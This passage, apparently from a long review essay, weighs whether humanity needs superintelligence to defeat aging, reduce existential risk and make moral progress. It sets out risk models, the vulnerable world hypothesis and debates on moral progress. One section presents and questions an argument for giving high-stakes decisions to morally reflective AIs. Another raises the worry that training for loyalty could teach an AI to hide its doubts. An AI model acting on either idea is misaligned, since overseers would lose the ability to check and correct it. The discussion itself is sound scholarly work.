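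Javorsky's evidence that medicine already has enough intelligence is weaker. She says that, by some estimates, the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, while cancer deaths and drug approvals barely changed. The 73-day figure is a projection made in 2011. American regulators now approve about twice as many new drugs a year as they did in the 2000s. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, but more than 600,000 Americans still die of cancer each year because the population has grown and aged. Javorsky also said in the interview that medicine had yet to cure any complex chronic disease, but the producers corrected her in the notes to *AI and Cancer*, citing hepatitis C and some leukemias.

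She is more persuasive when she says that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. Adding a million human-level AIs might achieve little. But a much better scientist could still be useful, because some of the obstacles she describes are partly intellectual. She thinks the most valuable technical advance would be to find early signs of whether a treatment will work, and a superintelligence might well find them sooner.

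If Javorsky is right, defeating aging does not require superintelligence. People made the rules and prices she criticizes and can change them. They can also collect better data, though this may take decades. She contrasts the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on building superintelligence in 2026.

### Whether the body is too complicated for people

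Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* describes AI companies as assuming that problems as hard as cancer need superintelligence. One argument for that assumption is that the body has too many interacting parts for any human to follow. The roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins form about 200 million possible pairs and more than a trillion groups of three. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks she underestimates the need for better AI. He writes in *F Cancer* that bodies consist of "trillions of interacting molecules" and that each body is different. Many drugs probably fail in trials because they work for only some people and nobody knows which.

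This is a good argument that human minds need help, but narrow AI could provide it. The World Economic Forum (2026) notes that AI can now take in genetic data and maps of the cells in a tumor on a scale that people cannot, although hospitals and laboratories would first have to pool their data. Javorsky says that simulating one person for a week would take longer than the age of the universe, even if computer chips covered the Earth. But AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein without simulating how it folds, so a useful model of the body might not need to simulate every molecule either.

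People can also change a complicated system without understanding all of it. Yamanaka began with 24 candidate genes, which can form almost 17 million combinations. He put all 24 into cells at once, saw that some cells reverted, and then left out one gene at a time to see which ones mattered. The cells changed the activity of thousands of other genes by themselves.

Evolution has lengthened lives without any understanding of aging. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and a 2018 study of more than 3,000 naked mole-rats found that their death rate did not rise with age. In 1993, scientists doubled the lifespan of a tiny worm by changing a single gene. Such a simple change is unlikely to do the same in people, and whales differ from us in many genes that act from the embryo onward. Still, the whales and mole-rats show that mammals can age more slowly than we do.

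The hardest problems of aging may appear only at ages nobody has reached. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so nobody knows what would go wrong in a 200-year-old. Doctors would find out only as people reached that age. A superintelligence would have no such patients to study either, though it might predict more of the problems. Slow progress would still be enough if medicine fixed each problem before it killed many people.

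If defeating aging took 500 years, humanity's long-term potential would hardly suffer, since a planet can support the same number of people at once whether they live for 80 years or 1,400. The people who died in the meantime would bear the loss. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 31 billion over 500 years, although no treatment would have prevented all of these deaths.

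### How much risk people now alive should accept

Bostrom's 97% limit on the acceptable risk of launching superintelligence now rather than never assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without it and 1,400 with it (1 − 40/1,400). The 40 years are global life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. The 1,400 years assume that everyone's yearly death rate stays at 0.07%, roughly that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

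The 97% depends on the assumption that people have no other way of getting the 1,400 years. Suppose that people now alive have, on average, a probability r of getting the same gain from human-led medicine. Without superintelligence, they can then expect 1,400r + 40(1 − r) years, and the highest acceptable risk becomes

(1 − r) × (1 − 40/1,400)

If r is 25%, people can expect to live 380 more years without superintelligence, and the limit falls to about 73%. If r is 50%, the limit is 49%. Someone who agrees with Olshansky and puts r at 5% would still get a limit of 92%.

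A single average also hides large differences between people. For an 80-year-old with nine years left and no chance of a human-led cure, the limit is over 99%. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left and an even chance of such a cure, it is about 48%. Bostrom similarly says that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

The limits fall further if people care less about distant years. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore also tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, and others in which people discount the future by a few percent a year. The table applies his main assumptions to the choice between now and never.

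| How people value future years | Highest acceptable risk with no chance of a human-led cure | With a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 73% |
| Each extra year counts for less | 93% | 70% |
| Years count for 3% less for each year of waiting | 44% | 33% |

Discounting makes the biggest difference because, at 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40. Bostrom also allows for life being better after superintelligence. If it were twice as good, the 44% would rise to 72%.

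### What a longer wait costs

Bostrom considers a breakthrough in anti-aging medicine as a hypothetical and does not estimate how likely it is. He thinks medicine is unlikely to cut death rates quickly around the time superintelligence becomes possible, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If death rates did fall to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve, he finds that the best pause before launch would be longer. At a discount rate of 3%, it would not be dramatically longer, because most of the safety gains in his model come early in the pause. At 1.5%, some pauses become much longer, mainly when the risk from AI starts out very high. He thinks it could be right to launch eventually even if nobody died, because superintelligence might greatly improve people's lives.

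In his simpler model, better medicine makes a much longer wait worthwhile if nobody discounts the future. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years, which leaves a 19% risk at launch. If medicine halved the death rate today, the best wait would be about 15 years and the remaining risk 10%. If medicine cut the death rate by 90%, the best wait would be about 32 years and the remaining risk under 2%.

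Nine years is probably too short a wait even without new medicine. Bostrom assumes that everyone is equally likely to die in any given year, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. Only 62 million actually do, because most people are young and will not die for decades. His model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. If about 1% of the people now alive died each year, a reasonable guess for the next two decades, the best wait would be about 17 years and the remaining risk about 8%.

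### The objection about consent

Haggstrom accepts that superintelligence with the right aims would have excellent prospects of radically extending life. He objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people would live and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks an ordinary person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens to humanity after they die. Bostrom finds that love for children and love for parents roughly cancel out, but he counts only relatives who are already alive.

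Haggstrom would require informed consent. Asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

A majority vote on whether to launch superintelligence would not fully solve the problem. If most people voted to wait, the old and the sick, who might have voted to go ahead, would lose their only chance of a much longer life. But a launch that went wrong would kill everyone, including those who had voted against it. Human-led research on aging imposes much less on people who do not want it, because the patients who received ER-100 volunteered, and they are the ones the treatment could harm.

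## Lasting safety from extinction without superintelligence

A cure for aging would not protect people from extinction. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, a person who never aged or fell ill would still have only an even chance of living another 700 years. Most comparisons between building superintelligence and doing without it have depended mainly on this yearly risk. At 0.1%, a thousand years of human-led work would probably end in disaster, while at 0.001% it would be nearly safe. Anyone who wants humanity to forgo superintelligence therefore has to show that people could lower the risk by themselves and keep it low.

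### Why the risk has to keep falling

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord compares existential security to fire safety. He says humanity has to put out the fires burning now and set up whatever will stop later ones from getting out of hand.

A low risk is not enough if it never changes. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is 1% in every century, humanity's chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Now suppose that the risk starts ten times higher, at 10%, but halves every century. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then

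0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%

The risk also has to fall fast enough. If it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and 10%/n in century n, it approaches zero, but a catastrophe is still certain eventually because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. That might take a very long time, since humanity would have a 47% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries and a 24% chance of lasting a million.

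### How large the risks are

In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that AI had a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The table gives his guesses for the other dangers and the direction in which he thought the main risks had moved by 2024.

| Source | Chance in a century | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 | |
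| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | |

Together these come to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year, which is close to the Stern Review's 0.1%. Both figures are guesses, so their agreement is weak support for either. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers show only "the right order of magnitude".

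He gave no new numbers in 2024 because he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of the risks had changed enough to alter them. Climate risk fell partly because emissions were no longer following the worst path scientists had considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, was due to expire in February 2026, and the foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction had left the field.

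Natural disasters add very little to the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even at that limit, humanity would have a 50% chance of lasting 600,000 years. Almost all the danger in Ord's table comes from human inventions, and 96% of it from engineered pandemics and the rows for other and unforeseen human-made risks.

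### What ordinary technology and institutions can do

Asteroids are the best understood of these dangers. Astronomers have found more than 90% of the nearby ones that are at least a kilometer wide. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. But *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) points out that Ord thinks research on deflecting asteroids may be a bad idea, because miners or armies could use the same technology to send one toward Earth. The worry is reasonable. Ord put the chance of a catastrophic impact at one in a million per century, so even a slight chance of misuse would outweigh the protection.

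Pandemic defenses have no such drawback. Ord describes machines that could detect a new virus before anyone felt ill by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or airport air. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could then slow its spread. These tools work on engineered diseases as well as natural ones, they require little effort from the public, and research on them doesn't help attackers. They would also recover part of their cost by preventing colds and flu.

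Perfect defenses against engineered pandemics would raise humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years at Ord's level of risk from 40% to 56%. Eliminating the risks from nuclear war, climate change and asteroids would raise it only to 41%. So far, the obstacle to such defenses has been money and politics. Ord had expected a visible threat to unite humanity, but during COVID the unity lasted a few months. Afterward, the British and American governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

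Governments can reduce a danger without new technology, as they have with nuclear weapons. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War and has about 12,000 now. There was no known way for an all-out war with present arsenals to cause extinction, which is why Ord did not rate the risk higher. Governments could preserve that safety margin by limiting their arsenals, but he thinks arsenals are now more likely to grow.

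Settling space would protect humanity from anything that destroys a single planet. If ten settlements each had an independent 9% risk of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in 29 billion. But some dangers would reach every settlement. If one catastrophe in a hundred destroyed them all, the risk of extinction would be 0.09% a century, and humanity would have a 41% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries.

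Thorstad doubts that settling space would lower the risk of extinction enough to secure a very long future. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disagrees, because species generally survive better when they are spread widely. Both points have some force, and much depends on distance. People on Mars could catch a plague from Earth, but on a ship traveling to another star at 1% of the speed of light, a plague would kill the travelers or die out centuries before the ship arrived. A hostile probe could still reach settlements around other stars.

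### Inventions that anyone could use

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes what an unforeseen danger might look like. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not confiscate all the world's glass, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other physicists would rediscover it. Somebody would soon destroy a city, and others would do the same.

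Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it, and he attributes this to luck. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

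- governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns;
- no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true without humanity going extinct. But a world that suffered such disasters repeatedly might never reach technological maturity. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question and thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

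He finds most remedies too weak. Researchers could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would buy time. He suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would devastate the world if one such person had it or only if 100,000 did. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the five powers of ten in that range, halving the number of such people covers only about 6% of the possibilities, because a halving spans about 0.3 powers of ten.

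Bostrom thinks the only general protection is policing that can stop anyone who starts preparing an attack, combined with global governance that can restrain states. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck that records video and sound. AI programs would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behavior. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Narrow AI could do this monitoring, so even a vulnerable world might not need superintelligence.

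In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. Engineers build new technologies step by step from existing ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead toward dangerous inventions and avoid them. Such a map would be useful but would have gaps, because even leading experts can fail to foresee an invention. In a speech in September 1933, the leading nuclear physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading a newspaper report of the speech.

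Ćirković also argues that totalitarian governments turn people into would-be destroyers, so mass surveillance could create the enemies it was supposed to catch. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is poor evidence, and democracies can produce would-be destroyers too. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons to kill nearly all humans.

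Another reply to Bostrom is that a dangerous invention may have an antidote, as a new virus may have a vaccine. Bostrom agrees that a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology arrives. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries about inventions with no practical antidote. He calls any cheap, simple method of causing a global catastrophe a "recipe for ruin" and expects people to find some eventually under present institutions. He thinks superintelligence would greatly speed up their discovery, and says he would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. So superintelligence might have to protect humanity from weapons that would otherwise have arrived much later.

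### One large risk or many small ones

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in a certain condition, such as living in a world with nuclear arsenals, and the total risk grows with time. They face a step risk once, when they make a particular change, such as launching a superintelligence. Waiting can make a step safer if people use the time to prepare, but it exposes them to state risks for longer.

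Superintelligence might end many state risks by doing the policing and governing that Bostrom thinks people do badly. Whether that is worth the step risk depends on how quickly people could make themselves safe without it. If the yearly risk is h today and gradually halves every H years, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−hH/ln 2). The table sets h to 0.09%, based on Ord's estimates. The last column shows the highest risk from superintelligence that would be worth accepting, assuming that the choice is now or never, that a successful superintelligence would end all other danger, and that either route leads to an equally good future.

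| Years people take to halve the risk | Chance of surviving indefinitely | Highest acceptable risk from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 88% | 12% |
| 300 | 68% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 73% |
| The risk never falls | 0% | Anything below 100% |

If people can also wait before launching superintelligence, better pandemic defenses and other ordinary safety measures make it less urgent, because the best wait is longer in a safer world. In the earlier example of Binder's model, in which research cut the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best wait was 38 years. If ordinary safety measures had reduced the yearly risk from everything else from 0.1% to 0.001%, the best wait would be about 81 years, by which time the risk from AI would be about one in 10,000.

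But in the model, individual governments also have a reason to launch too early. A government that feared a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would serve its own interests best by launching once the risk fell to about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 8% could then make humanity less safe, because that government would decide to launch.

Forgoing superintelligence would turn the step risk of a launch into a state risk, because somebody might build one in secret in any year. If the chance of a secret launch were 0.2% a year, and half of such launches ended in catastrophe, they would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, more than all the risks in Ord's table combined. Cheaper computers would make a secret launch easier, so the ban would have to get stricter to keep the risk from rising.

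### Whether growth brings safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether the risk might fall just because people get richer. They begin with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If progress stops, people face the same risk every year until it destroys them. Faster progress reduces the time they spend at each dangerous level, so in this model speeding up all technologies equally can never raise the total risk.

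This gives no reason to expect later technologies to be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can sacrifice consumption for safety. The yearly risk becomes

h = K × Aᵃ × xᵇ

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and K is a constant. In their example, a is 1 and b is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the risk.

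How much consumption a society will sacrifice for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer. If γ is above 1, a rich society gains little from consuming more and would lose much in a catastrophe. Its best policy is to give up a growing share of consumption, and the risk rises for a while before falling toward zero fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists draw for pollution. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain.

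They set γ at 1.5, a typical estimate, and today's risk at 0.1%, following the Stern Review. The risk then peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

These results assume that technology improves by 2% a year forever, which human scientists may not manage. For technology that grows only in proportion to tᵏ, where t is time, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the smallest k that leaves any chance of lasting survival, which is 5 with the values in their example. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, a constant number of researchers would achieve a k of only about 0.3. On these assumptions, a civilization with a fixed number of human researchers would eventually destroy itself.

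That is a serious argument for needing more than human science, but it depends on parameter values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose partly to produce a clear graph. Their planner also discounts the future by 2% a year. A more patient society could hold consumption at today's level and spend every later gain on safety. With the same slow science, it could survive as long as b exceeded a by more than 3.1, though nobody has measured a or b.

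Stopping looks much better if the danger comes from developing technologies and not from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation is then the safest path. Real dangers are of both kinds. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists, while an experiment with a new virus is dangerous mainly when someone performs it. The settlers could reduce both dangers by giving up the riskiest research and continuing the rest. The basic model does not allow this because it speeds up or slows down everything together.

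### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks there is little reason to expect the risk to fall. People who believe the present is unusually dangerous usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. He criticized an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model for treating consumption as the source of the danger. The 2024 version, in which technology raises the risk, largely addresses that criticism.

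It does not answer his doubts about politics. Even the largest countries would suffer only part of the loss from a global catastrophe, so each would rather let others pay to prevent it. Politicians who face an election in a few years also have little reason to protect people who will live a thousand years from now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that policy is optimal and concede that severe and lasting policy failures could overturn their conclusions.

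Thorstad is also skeptical that humanity will grow wise enough to protect itself, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped and Ord still hopes. If humanity united, for example, a country with 5% of the world's population would have twenty times as many people to protect, and India and China, with more than 15% each, would have less than seven times as many. He considers a twentyfold increase in concern far too small.

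It is too small for his purpose. He is testing whether reducing risk today has astronomical value, which requires the risk to stay extremely low for an extremely long time. Reaching technological maturity requires less. If twenty times as much concern cut Ord's 9% risk per century by a factor of twenty, humanity would have a 96% chance of surviving a thousand years. More concern may not reduce the risk in proportion, but even a fivefold cut would give an 83% chance.

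### What it would demand of governments

Safety without superintelligence looks possible, because people could greatly reduce every known danger with existing or foreseeable tools. To cut the yearly risk from 0.09% to 0.001%, they would have to halve it between six and seven times. Governments would have to pay for pandemic defenses even in centuries without pandemics, maintain arms control between countries that distrust each other, and enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence while the computers needed to build one got cheaper. Thorstad asks whether institutions founded today could last for millions of years, but they would not need to if each generation replaced them before they failed.

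How much freedom people would have to give up depends on what inventions are still to come. If the dangerous ones resemble the atomic bomb, which needs rare materials and large factories, treaties and inspectors may be enough. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after their invention. Bostrom suggests similar controls for biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA and checking the backgrounds of employees at laboratories that handle the most dangerous material. Most people would hardly notice such rules.

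If someone discovers a weapon as easy to make as the glass-and-battery bomb, those controls will fail, and people will need something like Bostrom's necklaces. Bostrom notes that in some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone made the invention, so governments would have to impose it on people who could not yet see the danger. A government with that much power could become a tyranny nobody could ever overthrow, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Superintelligence does not avoid this problem, since whoever controlled one could have the same power.

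## Whether moral progress needs superhuman AI

A civilization can be safe and still waste its future. For example, its people might be peaceful and rich while the machines that do their work can suffer and nobody believes it. Bostrom would call that a flawed realization. Avoiding it takes moral progress, meaning improvement in what people value and how they treat others. Some writers doubt that humans can make enough of it without minds better than their own.

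### How small the target may be

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as making sure it survives. He supposes an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, followed by a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the best future's value (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). These figures are close to his own guesses, though he is less sure that anyone knows how to make the surviving future better.

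MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live as they like, without war and with little animal suffering. They think it could still miss most of the achievable value, because its people might be wrong about digital minds, what makes a life go well, or who should own the stars.

A civilization might also be wrong about how to value populations. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. On a critical-level view, each life contributes its well-being minus a fixed critical level, so a life below that level subtracts value. Suppose the same resources could support either a million people with a well-being of 2 each or a thousand people with 100 each. On the total view, the large population is worth 2,000,000 and the small one 100,000. With a critical level of 5, the large one is worth −3,000,000 and the small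 one 95,000. Acting on the critical-level view when the total view is true would lose 95% of the available value, and the reverse mistake would lose more than all of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many such factors. A future that scored 80% on each of five factors would then be worth 33% of the maximum. One that scored 100% on four and 5% on the fifth would be worth 5%.

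If common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, a 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitive, and add that it might still be wrong to take such a gamble. Someone who finds the comparison absurd could reasonably conclude that more futures are near-best than they think. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best value could still be wonderful.

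A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it, but in ethics it is difficult to know where to aim. *Convergence and Compromise*, a later essay from Forethought, the research group that published the series, notes that aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine.

### Why people might aim badly

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a good long-term future depends on many philosophical questions that humans find hard to answer. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he lists human flaws that he thinks won't be fixed just by having more time to reflect. People overrate their own philosophical ability, care a lot about status, and fall for flattery and plausible arguments. He expects these flaws to be hard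 to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence.

Self-interest distorts moral judgment too. Slaveholders had a motive to believe that slavery was right, and settlers whose economy ran on digital workers would have a motive to believe that software cannot suffer. Even sincere intuitions may be unreliable, because evolution shaped them to help our ancestors reproduce. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that this also complicates aligning AI with human values, since those values are in doubt.

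In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that humans should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about morality and change their minds. He thinks designers could make these AIs more compassionate than evolution made us, and that they would know more and decide faster.

He guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one guided by the correct view. A future without moral guidance, which he expects if humans stay in charge, would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best. If so, even a 2% chance that AIs would find and follow the correct view would justify handing control to them, provided that failure was no worse than human rule. His argument therefore depends mostly on his pessimism about humans, which history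 gives some reason to question.

### Moral progress without machines

In the fourth century, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned owning human beings, with little effect. In 1787, British campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade. They gathered evidence, petitioned Parliament and publicized the testimony of formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people had already won their freedom by revolt. The moral argument against slavery had been available for well over a thousand years, so the main obstacles had been a lack of political power and of the will to act.

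The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that evolution gave people a flexible moral psychology. When people feel threatened by outsiders, disease or scarcity, they tend to limit their concern to their own group. When they feel secure, they can extend it to strangers and even to animals. Good institutions provide that security and let people criticize accepted practices. If they are right, safe and open societies could keep making moral progress for as long as they lasted, without superhuman AI.

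A commenter on Dai's essay thinks people became kinder mainly because machines made cruelty less useful. Technology surely helped, but many historians think British slavery was still profitable when Parliament acted against it. The commenter's stronger evidence is that most people say they oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being. Past moral change is also hard to judge fairly, because people judge it by the values it produced.

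Enslaved people could describe their suffering, which helped abolitionists because listeners knew from their own lives what pain was. Future reformers may lack this advantage with digital minds, whose reports of contentment or agony may reflect only how their makers trained them. Moral progress on digital minds probably needs a theory of consciousness as well as sympathy, and superhuman AI might find such a theory sooner than humans would.

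### How well AI handles moral questions

In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the Ethicist column in *The New York Times*. These ratings are evidence of what readers find convincing, but fluent advice can be convincing and still be wrong.

In the same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that the language models they tested gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But in moral dilemmas, most models leaned toward answering "no," so rewording a question could flip their advice, which did not happen with people's answers. The researchers traced this bias to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's inconsistent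 advice still shifted participants' moral judgments, and participants underestimated how much.

All these models are now out of date, and newer ones may not have the same faults. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students, though he bases this on his impression rather than a test.

### Checking a better philosopher

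A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but we have no comparable way to check an answer about population ethics. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that humanity could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

One of his proposals relies on the fact that people can often recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. But errors could accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that all ten generations did so would be about 60%. On a Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The discussion also covered the danger that developers would reject moral conclusions they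 found weird, and so lock in something mediocre.

The researcher Carl Shulman has another proposal. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask that one about ethics. This is more promising, because developers could check the reasoning against facts. However, a method that works well for forecasting might work poorly for ethics, particularly if moral conclusions depend on starting with the right intuitions.

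Training could also distort an AI's answers to moral questions. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that a competent philosopher should be unsure what values are, and therefore whether serving humans is always right. Developers who train an AI to be certain of its loyalty may push it toward whatever moral theory best fits obedience, or teach it to hide its doubts. One reply to Dai suggests having one system do philosophy without acting on it while others follow instructions. If that worked, humanity could have excellent moral advice without a superintelligent agent, though the philosophical system might still be superhuman in its field.

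### Being told the answer

Even if a machine found the moral truth, people might accept it without understanding it. The philosopher Alison Hills has argued that moral understanding matters as well as true belief. In her example, a woman who has always enjoyed eating meat learns from a reliable friend that it is wrong, and believes it without knowing why. Her belief is true, but she could not defend it or easily apply it to a new case.

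Whether she understands makes no difference to the animals, so long as she stops eating them. Hills's point is stronger over a very long future, because people who only follow instructions could not tell if the instructions became bad. An AI that offers arguments people can check is much safer in this respect than one that only states conclusions, but some correct arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow.

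Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), separates learning facts from changing what one values. AI could greatly speed up the learning. But a person would not start valuing a particular crystal structure above everything else just because an AI simulated his future self and reported that he would do so after enough thought. Torges thinks people change their values through experience and practice, over something like a human lifetime. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if you know a wiser version of yourself would want something, you have a reason to bring it about. As a compromise, he suggests present human values could govern nearby space while distant regions went to whatever produced the most value.

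### Making people better

If human motives are the problem, people might try to change them directly. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality evolved for small groups and short time spans, while technology now lets a few people harm millions. They wanted research into drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, alongside moral education.

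The evidence that drugs can improve people's morals is weak. In a 2010 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less likely to approve of harming one person to save several. Whether that is an improvement depends on the moral theory. Some studies found that the hormone oxytocin increased trust, but others found that it made people favor their own group, and many results in this field have failed to replicate.

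The philosopher John Harris objected that moral enhancement would threaten the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has no merit. Persson and Savulescu answered that stronger altruism need not make anyone less free than people who are already kind. A more practical difficulty is that unenhanced people would have to choose which motives to strengthen, so mistakes in their values would shape the next generation. Buchanan and Powell's account suggests that security and better institutions are a safer way to bring out motives people already have.

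### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord have proposed that humanity should make itself safe and then think carefully before doing anything irreversible, in a period they call the long reflection. In 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or even a million. *For A Deep Reflection* defends a more modest version, in which people wait for better decision-makers, possibly including better AI, before making choices that would last for billions of years.

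Ord explains in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, and ideally to last thousands of years. Humanity would use safer, narrower tools, such as Wikipedia and theorem provers. People could keep inventing ordinary things but would delay radical steps, such as settling the galaxy, until they understood the risks. He is hopeful because philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have greatly improved human morals over three thousand years, often when very few people were free to think about morality.

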